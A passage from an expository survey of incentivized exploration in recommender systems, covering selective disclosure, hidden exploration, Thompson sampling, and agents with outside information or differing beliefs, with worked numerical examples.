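Background learning also replaces some exploration. With background learning at 0.5, the planner stops exploring when its belief that the product is good falls to 0.435, instead of 0.353, because news is likely to come anyway.

These two effects push the value of selective disclosure in opposite directions. The table below varies the level of background learning in Che and Hörner's formulas and keeps their other numbers. It gives welfare as a share of what agents would get if everybody knew the product's quality at launch.

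| Background learning (ρ) | Full transparency | Selective disclosure | Planner who gives orders | Years of exploration under selective disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 47% | None |
| 0.05 | 29% | 44% | 55% | 5.7 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 68% | 71% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 81% | 0.5 |

Che and Hörner prove that their selective disclosure policy produces more exploration than full transparency when the prior is between the stopping belief and the cost, but the gain in welfare can be very small. With the paper's figure of 0.25, selective disclosure adds less than two percentage points to what full transparency achieves. It helps most when the planner's own research is weak but not absent.

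In an extension, the planner chooses how much research to do, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount. In a numerical example, Che and Hörner find that the planner should do the most research at launch and then gradually less, continuing for some time after exploration has stopped. At the start it does even more than a fully transparent planner would, because early research also makes its recommendations credible. Their real-world example is the music service Pandora, which hires musicologists to classify songs by about 450 attributes.

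### Recommendations that everyone can see

So far each user has seen only her own recommendation, as on a personalized home page. Star ratings are public, which makes unwarranted recommendations harder to hide. A planner with good news would recommend the product to everyone. If later users can see that it recommended the product to only a quarter of earlier users, they know it had no good news and ignore the recommendation.

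The problem arises because people can see past ratings. If they saw only the current one, the planner could show a good rating during a randomly chosen quarter of each hour. A visitor who saw a good rating could not tell whether she had arrived during that quarter of an hour or after real good news. This would not work on a site such as Amazon, which shows all its past reviews.

The planner can't start a campaign on a date fixed in advance either. Suppose its rule is to recommend the product to everyone from the tenth month, with or without news. An agent who sees the first recommendation on the first day of that month knows the rule prompted it, because news is very unlikely to have arrived at that exact moment.

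Che and Hörner's solution is to choose the starting date at random. The probability that the planner has started a campaign by time t, if no news has arrived, is

F(t) = p₀(1 − c)(1 − e^(−λρt)) / [(1 − p₀)c − p₀(1 − c)e^(−λρt)].

In the example, the planner has started a campaign for 15 percent of the products still without news after one year, and for 31 percent of those still without news after three. By then its belief that such a product is good has fallen to 0.353, and it never starts a campaign for the other 69 percent. This restraint makes its recommendations credible, because a product has exactly a two-thirds chance of being good when it is first recommended, which is just enough for agents to follow the recommendation.

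Once they do, the planner can leave the recommendation up, and the agents who come later have no reason to change their minds. Everyone uses the product until news arrives or the planner's belief falls to 0.353. A campaign that starts after a year without news lasts at most about five months.

Public recommendations lead to slower exploration on average and lower welfare than private recommendations. On the scale of the table above, public recommendations achieve 67.2 percent, private recommendations 68.3 percent and full transparency 66.7 percent.

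### When agents differ, follow blindly or wait

Users with different tastes can take the place of background learning. Suppose a new film suits either type a viewers or type b viewers, and the planner can tell the types apart by their viewing history. Viewers will watch only if they think there is at least a 40 percent chance that the film suits them, and everyone starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that it suits type b. Type a viewers will then watch without persuasion. As long as they report nothing, the planner slowly becomes more confident that the film suits type b. When this belief reaches 40 percent, the planner can start recommending the film to type b viewers as well. They can infer from the recommendation that type a viewers have not confirmed the film as theirs, which raises their own belief from 30 to 40 percent. From then on, the planner can do everything it would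 do if it could order viewers to watch.

Differences in cost are harder to handle. If the planner can observe them, it sends more unwarranted recommendations to people with low costs, who are easier to persuade. If it can't, it has to choose one frequency for everyone. If that frequency is too high for high-cost users, they ignore every recommendation, including the genuine ones. In the 2015 version, Che and Hörner prove that full transparency is the best policy if costs are uniformly distributed and the planner cannot observe them. This is a serious limitation, since a platform may know only roughly how much a particular user values an evening.

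Suppose 10 percent of users follow any recommendation without question, the planner can't identify them, and there is no background learning. The planner should then begin by recommending the product to everyone. Only these naive users follow, but their reports give the planner real information, and its credibility with the others grows. With the other numbers of the example unchanged, after about 18 months the planner can persuade more than 10 percent of users by keeping within the cap, so it switches to that policy. Che and Hörner compare the first phase to the aggressive campaigns that often accompany a new show. The naive users bear all the losses in this phase. The sceptical users also miss out, because they ignore the planner even if it already has good news.

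Uncertainty about the launch date helps the planner for the same reason that uncertainty about one's place in line helps when payoffs are fixed. If the product is likely to stay on the market long enough, the planner can achieve the first-best outcome. But Lyu (2024) points out in *Information Design for Social Learning on a Recommendation Platform* that many products, including books, films and video games, have public launch dates.

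The results change most when people can wait. The 2015 version lets the first of the two audiences wait for the second showing. With the numbers used above, the planner could then send unwarranted recommendations to fewer than 2 percent of the first audience instead of 47 percent, because anyone who expects only to break even would rather come back when the planner knows more. In the continuous version, the best policy can start with a blackout, during which the planner withholds even good news. Recommendations then surge and gradually decline.

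Later work also finds reasons to hold back good news from people who can wait. In *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, Knoepfle and Salmi (2024) study the adoption of a new technology and conclude that the planner should publish bad news at once and delay good news, which makes every agent better off. Chen, Eraslan and colleagues (2024) consider products such as vaccines, where the planner watches for bad news. Even when the planner has seen no bad news, it recommends the product only with some probability, and once it doesn't recommend the product, it stays silent from then on. Che and Hörner's advice to share good news immediately therefore depends on agents having to decide as soon as they arrive.

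### Whether a platform would act like the planner

Che and Hörner assume that the planner maximizes the total benefit to its users and keeps to its rule. They defend the first assumption by pointing to subscription platforms such as Netflix, which do well by keeping users satisfied. The 2015 version adds that platforms competing on membership fees have to offer subscribers as much value as possible. A subscriber sees products of many different ages, so she gains more from those that earlier users have tested than she loses by exploring others. This is a good answer to the complaint that early users get nothing, at least for people who use a platform a lot.

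Competition can also discourage exploration. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) simulates two firms that learn from their users, who choose between the firms based on recent performance. A firm that experiments too much may damage its reputation and lose users, and with fewer users it learns less than its rival. A platform facing such competition might explore less than Che and Hörner's planner, even if everyone would gain from more exploration in the long run.

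They concede in a footnote that a platform paid through advertising may recommend too much, though they expect the fear of losing users to restrain it. The 2015 version considers a platform that maximizes use. It follows much the same policy but never stops sending unwarranted recommendations. In the example, when its belief has fallen to 0.2, it can still send them to 43 percent of users. Users keep following its advice because doing so leaves them no worse off on average, so incentive compatibility does not protect them from exploration that does more harm than good.

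Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, tested a film recommender in a randomized experiment. The profit-maximizing version left consumers worse off than a welfare-maximizing one, but no worse off than several systems in common use. This suggests those systems are not very close to Che and Hörner's planner either. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Inflated Recommendations*, find that a ban on exaggeration can raise welfare or backfire.

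*Recommendations with Costly Verification* (Gao and Ma, 2026) studies a self-interested platform whose users can check a product's quality themselves, with more difficulty for some than for others. Making checking easier never increases false recommendations when the platform can't commit, but a platform that can commit may respond with more of them, and users may end up worse off. This is because easier checking can lead people who were close to accepting recommendations on trust to check anyway. If few others are on the borderline, the platform gains little by being more accurate and exploits those who still don't check. Commitment, which helps a benevolent planner, can therefore hurt users when the planner has other aims.

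Even a benevolent planner needs commitment here, as it does when payoffs are fixed. If it cannot commit, according to the 2015 version, the outcome is the same as under full transparency. Che and Hörner suggest two ways to make the commitment credible. A platform with many products can limit how many it recommends, as Netflix did when it recommended ten films to each user, and users can punish a breach by ignoring its later advice. It can also build the limit into its technology. Pandora's musicologists need about 20 minutes to analyse a typical song, which limits how many songs the service can recommend.

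Both methods limit the number of recommendations, but users need to know what share of them is unwarranted. A list of ten films might contain seven that are confirmed to be good, or none. Users could estimate the share from how often the films disappoint them, but they would need to watch many films and know how many disappointments the rule allows.

Che and Hörner leave payments out of the model, arguing that a platform can't easily verify that a paid user tried the product and that payment may attract a biased group of reviewers. Hörner was more favourable to payments in an interview with the Toulouse School of Economics, *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018). He said that some users will receive terrible recommendations for the benefit of others, and called this a classic case in which firms should try to subsidize those users.

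## What theory shows for noisy outcomes and many options

A restaurant can serve a good meal one night and a bad one the next, and a review site may list hundreds of restaurants. Because outcomes vary, a planner needs many trials of each option, whereas the threshold policy for fixed payoffs needs only one.

In principle, the planner can still compute the best policy. Papanastasiou, Bimpikis and Savva (2018), in *Crowdsourcing Exploration*, do this with a linear programme, an optimization problem in which the objective and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Suppose each of two options either succeeds or fails on every trial. The planner's record then consists of four numbers, the successes and failures of each option so far. For each possible record and each option, the unknown is the probability of reaching that record and then recommending that option. The agents' total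 expected payoff and each agent's expected gain from following a recommendation are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so standard software can search for the best policy that agents will follow. But the programme quickly becomes very large, with 176,851 possible records after 100 agents and about 168 million after 1,000. Mansour and colleagues call the optimal policy computationally inefficient and note that Papanastasiou, Bimpikis and Savva also propose a more tractable rule of thumb.

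They also report one case in which the planner does as well as if it could give orders: everyone already knows one option's average payoff. Agents must start out preferring the uncertain option, since otherwise nobody would ever try it. The planner keeps recommending it through a few bad results and drops it only when a planner who gives orders would. An agent who still hears the recommendation can infer that the results have not been bad enough to drop the option, so it looks at least as good to her as it did at the start.

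Most other work gives up on the exact optimum and looks for simple policies whose regret grows slowly enough.

### Hiding exploration among honest recommendations

In the scheme of Mansour and colleagues, the planner randomizes its advice to each agent. Usually it gives honest advice, recommending whichever option looks best on the evidence so far. With probability ε it explores, which in the simplest version means recommending option 2 regardless of the evidence. The agent knows ε but not whether the planner is exploring.

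In the running example, option 1 yields between 0 and 1 and option 2 averages 0.4. Take 900 queues in which the first agent has tried option 1. Suppose the planner explores by recommending option 2 in 400 of them, chosen at random, and gives honest advice in the other 500. Among those 500, it recommends option 2 in the 200 queues where option 1 yielded less than 0.4. Switching gains the second agent an average of 0.2 in each of these 200 queues, or 40 points in total. In the 400 exploratory queues she loses an average of 0.1, which is also 40 points. An agent who follows a recommendation of option 2 therefore neither gains nor loses on average, and the planner can use up to 44 percent of its recommendations to explore.

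In general, she follows the recommendation if

(1 − ε) × E[max(G, 0)] ≥ ε × (μ₁ − μ₂),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the prior averages and G is the expected advantage of option 2 given the planner's evidence. In the example, E[max(G, 0)] is 0.08 and μ₁ − μ₂ is 0.1.

The threshold policy is more efficient when payoffs are fixed. It gets the second agent to try option 2 in 80 percent of queues, compared with 67 percent under hidden exploration, because random exploration also sends people away from option 1 when it has paid 0.95. But hidden exploration still works when outcomes are noisy.

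Suppose option 1 now succeeds or fails on each trial, and its success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A single failure lowers the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.33, so honest advice to switch is worth less than when the payoff was fixed. The planner can use 25 percent of its recommendations to explore after one trial of option 1, 33 percent after two and 41 percent after ten. With more trials, the share approaches the fixed-payoff figure of 44 percent.

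To collect k trials of each option, Mansour and colleagues divide the agents into phases of L people. Everyone in the first phase, which has at least k people, takes option 1. In each later phase, one randomly chosen agent takes option 2 and the others take whichever option looked best after the first phase. Agents follow these recommendations if L is at least

1 + (μ₁ − μ₂) / E[max(G, 0)].

In the noisy example with ten initial trials, this comes to 2.4, so phases of three agents are enough. The planner then has ten trials of each option after 40 agents. The phases never need to get longer, because the planner doesn't reveal any results between them.

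### Making any bandit algorithm incentive-compatible

The planner can let any bandit algorithm choose the option in exploratory rounds, instead of always recommending option 2, and give the algorithm only the results of those rounds. The algorithm then runs exactly as it would with obedient agents, but more slowly. This method, which computer scientists call a reduction, turns an ordinary bandit algorithm into an incentive-compatible one.

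The safe share of exploration is smaller if it has to be safe for any algorithm. An algorithm might choose option 2 only when option 1 has yielded a reward above 0.4, and agents would then lose 0.18 per exploratory round instead of 0.1. In the example, Slivkins's calculation then allows exploration in up to 31 percent of rounds. His theorem uses a simpler formula, a third of E[max(G, 0)], which gives only 2.7 percent. A planner that relied on it would explore far less than agents would accept.

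A share that is safe at the start remains safe. The planner can always ignore new evidence, so honest advice does not become less valuable on average as evidence accumulates.

After N₀ initial trials of option 1, the policy's regret over T agents is at most

N₀ + (1/ε) × (the algorithm's own regret over its exploratory rounds).

The bound holds because in any round honest advice is worth at least as much on average as the algorithm's choice. About εT rounds are exploratory. If the algorithm's own regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the policy's regret grows with √(T/ε). This is the best possible growth rate, and it improves on the T^(2/3) rate of Kremer and colleagues' method for noisy payoffs. But if agents will accept exploration in only 1 percent of rounds, the bound is ten times the regret the same algorithm would achieve with obedient agents.

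Mansour and colleagues concede that this factor can be arbitrarily large even with two options, and that in some cases it grows exponentially with the number of options. For example, people will try a tenth restaurant only if they think it is better than the other nine. Suppose that once people have tried those nine, each has an independent 50 percent chance of looking worse than the tenth. All nine then look worse in only one case in 512, so the system can rarely recommend the tenth honestly and can hide very little exploration among those recommendations.

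In return, the planner can choose an algorithm for its own purposes. Mansour and colleagues give the example of a planner that wants to find the worst options so that a regulator can ban them. Agents would normally avoid those options, but the reduction gets enough people to try them. The reduction can also give less biased data than ordinary reviews. People who rate a niche film mostly expected to like it, whereas people the planner chose at random are more typical of the whole audience.

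### Which options people will ever try

All this requires that honest advice sometimes favours option 2, which is Slivkins's condition for exploration. Formally, there must be some number n for which

E[μ₂ − μ₁ | the results of n trials of option 1] > 0

has a positive probability, where μ₁ and μ₂ now stand for the options' true averages.

The condition is sufficient because it makes E[max(G, 0)] positive after n trials, so some positive ε satisfies the inequality above. It is necessary for the same reason as with fixed payoffs: until somebody tries option 2, the planner has only option 1's results to work with, and if none of these could make option 2 look better, no message based on them can either. (The proof assumes that an indifferent agent takes option 1.)

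*The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) extends this to many options with independent payoffs. Under mild assumptions, the planner can get people to try an option if and only if each of its rivals has some chance of being worse than that option's prior average. Checking one rival at a time is enough because the payoffs are independent, so if each rival could be worse, all of them could be worse at once.

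### Thompson sampling

The reduction uses a coin toss to decide when to explore, but some standard bandit algorithms already choose at random. The best known is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. In each round, the algorithm uses the evidence so far to compute a probability distribution for each option's average. It then draws one value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. The chance that it picks an option therefore equals the probability, given the evidence, that the option is the best. It explores a lot when the evidence is weak and less as the evidence improves.

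Agents may refuse to follow Thompson sampling's recommendations at first. In the running example, after one trial of option 1, there is a 40 percent chance that option 2 is better, whether option 1 paid 0.1 or 0.9. Thompson sampling would therefore recommend option 2 to 40 percent of agents in either case. Agents would learn nothing about option 1's payoff from the recommendation, so they would ignore it.

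Sellke and Slivkins prove that agents will follow Thompson sampling once the planner has enough trials of every option. If the planner knew every option's true average, it would recommend only the best one, and agents would clearly gain by following. With N trials of each option, its estimates are off by something like 1/√N, and for large enough N these errors are too small to cancel the gain. A sufficient number is

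N = C × ln(1/q) / g².

Here q is the probability that the least promising option is the best one, and g is the smallest value of E[max(μᵢ − μⱼ, 0)] for any two different options i and j. C is a constant that the proof does not specify. In the running example, g is 0.2 and q is 0.4, so N is about 23 times C. The theorem shows that a fixed number of trials is enough however many agents come, but a planner cannot work out that number from it.

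Once Thompson sampling becomes incentive-compatible, it stays incentive-compatible as evidence accumulates, so agents continue to follow its recommendations. If all options have the same prior average, no initial trials are necessary.

The planner must fix the date of the switch to Thompson sampling in advance. If it switched as soon as it had enough trials, the timing could reveal what it had found. Sellke and Slivkins describe an initial procedure that usually spends a long time on option 2 if it is good, and then doesn't recommend it for a certain period. Someone who hears "option 2" during that period can tell that the planner has switched, which suggests that option 2 is bad.

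Thompson sampling's regret grows no faster than √(KT) for any prior, where K is the number of options. The need to persuade people therefore adds a fixed amount of regret from the initial trials, whereas the reduction multiplies total regret. For a long enough queue, the fixed addition results in much less regret.

A planner could pay for the initial trials. Under mild assumptions, the number of trials needed per option grows no faster than the number of options. If people's prior beliefs follow Beta distributions, a common type of prior, and are not too strong, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. A review site with 10,000 restaurants would then need about twice as many trials of each restaurant as a site with 100. Sellke and Slivkins suggest that restaurants could fund their own trials by paying an entry fee to be listed.

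### What the initial trials cost without payments

If the planner can't pay agents, it has to persuade them to make the initial trials as well. Sellke and Slivkins's method, like the threshold policy, relies on each test of option 2 making the next agent easier to persuade.

The planner takes the options in order of prior average, starting with the highest. It first explores each new option with a tiny probability, hiding this exploration among the rare cases where every earlier option has failed so often that the new one looks best. If it has explored, it can recommend the new option when the results are good. Agents expect to gain from these recommendations, so the planner can also explore in some of the cases where it has not yet done so. The probability that it has explored therefore grows by a fixed percentage in each phase.

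If that probability starts at one in a million and grows by 1 percent per phase, it reaches certainty after about 1,400 phases. A planner that explored with a constant probability of one in a million would need about a million phases on average. With K options and at least N trials of each, the total number of agents is of the order of

(K × N / G) × ln(1/(G × p)),

where p is the smallest starting probability. G is the smallest expected advantage of any option over the earlier ones, calculated like E[max(μ₂ − μ₁, 0)] for two options. The starting probability matters only through its logarithm, so a very unlikely start is affordable. A small G is much more expensive.

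Sellke and Slivkins also prove that no policy can need fewer than a certain number of agents. Everyone who takes option 2 must expect not to lose by it, so the expected gains and losses of all these people together can't be negative. At best, all T agents take option 2 when it is better and only one takes it when it is worse. To guarantee even a single trial, T must therefore satisfy

T × E[max(μ₂ − μ₁, 0)] ≥ E[max(μ₁ − μ₂, 0)].

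Suppose people expect option 1 to average 0.6 and option 2 to average 0.5, and their uncertainty about each follows a bell curve. The table gives the smallest number of agents that satisfies this inequality.

| Standard deviation of beliefs about each option's average | Fewest agents needed to guarantee one trial of option 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 41 |
| 0.025 | about 4,100 |
| 0.0125 | about 4.4 billion |

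Strong beliefs are the main obstacle to persuasion. For bell-curve and Beta priors, Sellke and Slivkins prove that the number of agents needed grows exponentially as beliefs become more certain, but only polynomially (as a fixed power) with the number of options.

This is less serious than it looks, because persuasion is slowest when beliefs are strong, and strong beliefs also leave little to learn. With a standard deviation of 0.025, an agent who always takes option 1 loses only 0.000024 on average compared with someone who knows which option is better. An agent who tries option 2 to explore loses 0.1. Even if one trial showed which option is better, a planner who could order agents to explore would need about 4,100 later agents to make up that loss. Sellke and Slivkins leave open whether the regret from the initial trials, as opposed to their number, must also grow exponentially.

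If the strongest belief is about a familiar option and all the other options are new, the number of agents needed depends on the second-strongest belief. A single well-known restaurant chain is therefore a manageable obstacle to getting people to try new places. Evidence that the chain is bad will be very rare, but this mainly affects the starting probability. With two well-known chains, the number of agents needed becomes exponential again, because the planner must also persuade people to try the chain they are fairly sure is worse.

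With other kinds of prior, the number of options can also matter a great deal. Suppose people believe that a new café is worth at most 0.5, while each of many established cafés could be worth anything from 0 to 1, with a prior average of 0.6. Someone the planner sends to the new café could instead pick an established one at random, and when the list is long, the average value of such a pick is almost certainly about 0.6. The new café beats that only if unusually many of the established ones are bad, and the probability of this falls exponentially as the list grows. The number of agents needed therefore grows exponentially too. If the new café might be worth 0.8, the problem disappears, because its chance of beating a random pick no longer shrinks towards zero.

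Sellke and Slivkins's general result depends on the same comparison between the highest payoff an option could have and the highest prior average of any option. In the favourable case, the number of agents their method needs grows at most with the cube of the number of options, and an improved version reduces this to linear growth. In the unfavourable case, some problems require exponentially many agents.

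The upper bound on the number of agents the method needs is far above the proven minimum. In general, it contains the cube of the ratio that gives the minimum, multiplied by further powers of the number of options. The results show how the number of agents grows, but a site could not use them to estimate how many visitors it needs.

### When one option's results say something about another

In many real choices, the options' payoffs are not independent. Ten stretches of road with two alternatives each make 1,024 possible routes from only 20 pieces of road, so a trip along one route also shows how fast its pieces would be in other routes. Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur (2024), in *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling*, report that Hu and co-authors (2022) extended the result on Thompson sampling to such combinatorial choices, assuming that the planner observes the outcome for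 each piece and that beliefs about the pieces are independent.

In another common structure, the linear one, each option has several features, and its average payoff is the sum of each feature multiplied by an unknown weight. For example, a bar might choose how much sweeter and spicier than usual to make a drink. If customers like extra sugar and spice, the weights are positive. Schiffer and Sellke (2025) report in *Geometry Meets Incentives* that Sellke (2023) proved that Thompson sampling is incentive-compatible in linear problems once there are enough initial data. But he also found that in some cases the number of trials needed to collect these data grows exponentially with the number of features.

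The reason is the shape of the set of options. Suppose the bar can set sugar and spice independently, each anywhere from −1 to 1, so the possible recipes form a square. If customers expect to like more of both, the corner with the most sugar and the most spice looks best. A little new evidence will not change this, so everyone keeps choosing that corner. Their reactions reveal only the sum of the weights on sugar and spice.

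Schiffer and Sellke replace the square with a disc, or a ball if there are more than two features. The best recipe is then the point on the edge that matches the estimated ratio of the weights, and even slight evidence moves it a little. Customers who follow the new recommendation try a slightly different mix, and their results give the planner some information about each weight separately. The planner can then justify a larger move, and each step at least doubles the amount of exploration in the new direction. About 20 doublings are enough to go from a millionth of the necessary amount to all of it. The number of trials therefore grows only polynomially with the number of features.

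The result holds only if people do not rule out too much in advance. If everyone were certain that extra sugar improves the drink, nobody could be persuaded to try less. When Schiffer and Sellke combine their method with Thompson sampling, they can guarantee only that agents lose at most a small amount by following recommendations. They expect the method to work for other smooth shapes but prove it only for the ball. The method suits choices that vary continuously, such as doses, better than a catalogue of films or restaurants, because a finite list of options forms a shape with corners.

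The reduction also works poorly for problems that require a sequence of decisions, such as a treatment plan in which each step depends on how the patient responded to the last. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the reduction does not scale to that many options. According to Slivkins, *Incentives and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Simchowitz and Slivkins, 2024) handles this case with a different technique.

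### When agents differ

Mansour and colleagues' reduction already covers agents who differ in ways the planner can see, such as a patient's age or a viewer's past ratings. The planner learns which option is best for each kind of person and recommends accordingly.

Inducing exploration is harder when people's tastes are private. A site that can't tell families from couples can't name the right restaurant for each visitor. It can instead publish a menu of recommendations, such as "families should go to the Italian place and couples to the Thai place", and let visitors follow the one that applies to them. But a couple also learns something from the recommendation to families, and the site has to make sure that this doesn't give the couple a reason to go elsewhere.

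*Bayesian Exploration with Heterogenous Agents* (Immorlica and co-authors, 2019) studies private tastes and aims to explore every option that people could be persuaded to try. Kalvit and colleagues point out that its method applies only to fixed payoffs, is slow to compute and does not weigh the drawbacks of exploration against its benefits.

Kalvit and colleagues adapt Thompson sampling to agents with private tastes. The planner draws one complete guess about how good each option is for each kind of person, then translates it into a message by a fixed rule that everyone knows. The message can be a menu like the one above, and it can include supporting details as well as the recommendation. Agents' beliefs about different options may be related, which Sellke and Slivkins do not allow. Kalvit and colleagues prove that agents will follow these messages if the planner starts with enough data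 and the data is sufficiently varied. The amount required does not depend on the number of agents.

They also show that some other standard algorithms become incentive-compatible after enough initial data, including UCB, which picks the option with the highest plausible average. However, they conclude that Thompson sampling is the better approach. Their guarantee for Thompson sampling depends only on the initial data, so it still holds for later agents if earlier ones ignored their recommendations.

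## What theory shows when agents have outside information or different beliefs

In most of these models, the planner knows everything its agents know, but real platforms rarely do. A driver may hear a traffic report on the radio, and a diner may have a friend who ate at the new restaurant last week. Most of the models also assume that agents share one prior known to the planner, follow a recommendation when they are indifferent, trust the planner's rule, and have no rival planner to turn to. Researchers have dropped each of these assumptions, and some matter much more than others.

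### Agents who may already know the results

Chakarov and colleagues use the running example to study outside information. Option 1 pays between 0 and 1, and option 2 pays 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Suppose each agent now has a 50 percent chance of having seen every earlier choice and payoff.

If some agents have seen the history and the planner can tell which ones, it can still induce exploration, but this takes about twice as many agents. The planner recommends to informed agents whatever looks best given what they know, and uses the threshold policy for the others.

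The problem is harder when the planner can't tell whether an agent is informed. If option 1 paid 0.6, for example, an informed agent would turn down option 2, which is worth only 0.4 on average. Chakarov and colleagues extend the usual definition of incentive compatibility to require that a recommendation be worth following whatever the agent may have seen. The planner can then recommend option 2 only if option 1 paid 0.4 or less, or if somebody has already tried option 2 and found it better. If option 1 paid more than 0.4, nobody ever tries option 2, just as under full transparency.

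The planner can do much better if it accepts that some agents will refuse. It recommends option 2 to agent 2 whenever option 1 yielded less than 0.8, as in the threshold policy. If she takes option 1 instead, the planner repeats the recommendation to agent 3, and so on until someone follows it. Half of the agents are uninformed, so this takes two attempts on average. Once someone has tried option 2, the planner can recommend the better option to everyone.

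Uninformed agents still have to find the recommendation worth following, and the paper's proof that they do has a gap. It assumes the recommendation is worth following at every stage of the policy. But if the planner is still repeating its first recommendation when agent 3 arrives, agent 2 must have been informed and refused. Option 1's reward must then have been between 0.4 and 0.8, and anyone who knew this would refuse too. Agent 3 follows the recommendation only because she doesn't know which stage the planner has reached. The table shows the situations in which she could be told "take option 2", over 1,000 queues in which she is uninformed.

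| What has happened so far | Queues | Agent 3's average gain from option 2 | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 paid less than 0.4, and option 2 paid 1 | 160 | 0.8 | 128 |
| Option 1 paid 0.4 to 0.8, and option 2 paid 1 | 80 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Option 1 paid 0.4 to 0.8, and agent 2 refused to try option 2 | 200 | −0.2 | −40 |
| Option 1 paid more than 0.8, and nobody has tried option 2 | 200 | −0.5 | −100 |

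She gains 20 points in total, so she follows the recommendation, and the fourth agent gains 110. The paper's conclusion therefore holds in its example, but only narrowly. If more than about 64 percent of agents were informed, agent 3 would refuse, and the planner would have to postpone exploration in the last row of the table until it had tested option 2 in more of the other cases.

Chakarov and colleagues call this a general policy because they allow the planner to send any message. The message that works is still "take option 2", and the only change is that the planner no longer needs everyone to obey. It could get the same result by saying "take option 2 unless you have seen the earlier results", which every agent would be willing to follow. This is a small menu, like the one for families and couples.

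### What counts as a reasonable choice

Outside information also makes it harder to say what a rational agent would do. An agent can normally work out what her predecessors did, because she knows the planner's rule and knows they followed it. But if some of them acted on private information, and she has no idea how often or what it was, she can't assign probabilities to their choices, so she can't calculate which option is best on average.

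Chakarov and colleagues therefore assume only that agents avoid dominated options. An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every situation the agent considers possible, and better in at least one. Each situation combines a prior that might be correct with a way earlier agents might reasonably have behaved. The planner has to succeed whichever undominated option each agent chooses.

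This also covers ties. Under the threshold policy, the planner can avoid them by lowering the threshold slightly, but ties that exist at the start are harder to handle. Suppose option 1 certainly pays 0.5 and option 2 is equally likely to pay anything between 0 and 1. Both pay 0.5 on average, so the first agent may take either, with unknown probability. If she takes option 1, the planner learns nothing, and the second agent might take option 1 for the same reason.

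The paper's solution is a message that may contain a made-up number. If the first agent took option 2, the planner tells the second agent what it paid. If the first agent took option 1, the planner draws a random number between 0.5 and 1 and announces that instead. An agent who hears "0.7" knows that either option 2 really pays 0.7 or nobody has tried it. In the first case option 2 is better than option 1, and in the second it is just as good. Option 1 is therefore dominated, and she takes option 2. (A bare recommendation of option 2 in the same cases would work equally well, without the invented number.)

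### Where no message helps

If every agent sees the full history, the planner knows nothing that they don't, so it can't influence them. But if one agent in a hundred is uninformed, the planner can still get option 2 tested, though it has to wait for about a hundred agents on average.

Conflicting beliefs can also keep the planner from getting agents to explore, even without outside information. In another of the paper's examples, one of options 1 and 2 pays 0.5 and the other pays 0, and agents have no idea which. Option 3 is equally likely to pay 0.25 or 0.55. Suppose the first agent takes option 3 and gets 0.25. If agents obey any recommendation that is not clearly bad, the planner can send the second agent to option 1, and her payoff will reveal which option is best. But if agents choose for themselves, the second agent may reasonably stay with option 3, because option 1 might pay 0. Everyone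 after her may do the same. The planner has seen only option 3, so it has nothing to tell them about the other two. The group may get 0.25 forever, even though 0.5 is available.

So obedience matters when people can't put probabilities on their uncertainty. Assuming that people follow advice whenever they cannot rule it out is much stronger than assuming that they follow it when they are exactly indifferent. Chakarov and colleagues prove these results for fixed payoffs and leave the case of noisy payoffs open.

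### Agents who can see other agents

Most people see only some of what others do. Chakarov and colleagues cite two papers by Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz on this kind of partial observation. The 2016 paper studies agents who can observe their neighbours in a social network. In the 2019 paper, each agent sees the choice and payoff of the agent just before her.

In the running example, letting agents see one predecessor hinders exploration as much as letting them see everything, because payoffs are fixed and a single observation reveals everything about option 1. If outcomes varied from trial to trial, one predecessor's result would reveal little, and the planner would still know much more than any agent.

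Agents who see only their predecessor's choice, like someone looking through a restaurant window, are easier to deal with, but the threshold policy can still fail. Under that policy, the second agent tries option 2 if option 1 paid less than 0.8, and the third agent is meant to try it in the remaining cases. If the third agent has seen the second take option 1, however, she can infer that option 1 paid more than 0.8, so she refuses to try option 2.

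The planner can get around this by making the second agent's choice less informative to those who come later. In 320 of 1,000 queues, option 2 has turned out to pay 1. Suppose the planner sends the third agent back to option 1 in 192 of these (60 percent). The fourth agent then sees her predecessor at option 1 and hears "take option 2". Either she is in one of those 192 queues and gains 0.6 on average, or she is in one of the 200 where nobody has tried option 2 and loses 0.5. Across these queues, her gains total 115 points and her losses 100, so she follows the recommendation. The third agent also has reason to follow a recommendation of option 1, because option 2 has paid 0 in most of the queues where she hears it.

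Under this manoeuvre, the third agents lose 115 points in total, and the fourth agents lose 100 by exploring. Each later agent gains only 8 points in total across all 1,000 queues, because option 2 can't improve much on an option that yields more than 0.8. So the manoeuvre is worthwhile only if at least 27 more agents are still to come. In this example, the planner can work around the leak, but only by giving some people advice it knows to be bad.

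### Agents whose beliefs the planner does not know

To calculate a threshold or a safe share of exploration, the planner needs to know what agents believe. In one version of Mansour and colleagues' method, the planner needs only the ranking of the options by prior average and some bounds on the payoffs. Even then, all agents must agree on the ranking, and their beliefs about different options must be independent.

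*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, by Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, drops these requirements. Agents may hold conflicting beliefs, and the planner does not need to know any of them. Instead, each agent must be somewhat unsure of her place in the sequence of agents.

This uncertainty helps for the same reason as in Kremer and colleagues' model with blocks of agents. In the running example, suppose the planner recommends option 1 to the first agent, option 2 to the second and the better option to everyone else. The second agent then loses 0.1 on average and each later agent gains 0.2, so an agent who hears "take option 2" and thinks she is equally likely to be second or third expects to gain by following the recommendation.

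A more pessimistic agent might think that option 2 has only a 10 percent chance of paying 1. By her estimate, the second agent loses 0.4, while each later agent gains only 0.05. She breaks even if she thinks she could be in any of nine places, from the second to the tenth. If all agents are at least this unsure of their place, the same policy works for both the optimist and the pessimist, and the planner doesn't need to know which type each agent is.

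What *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* adds to the model with blocks is an argument that also works when outcomes are noisy and beliefs differ.

### Why low swap regret makes advice worth following

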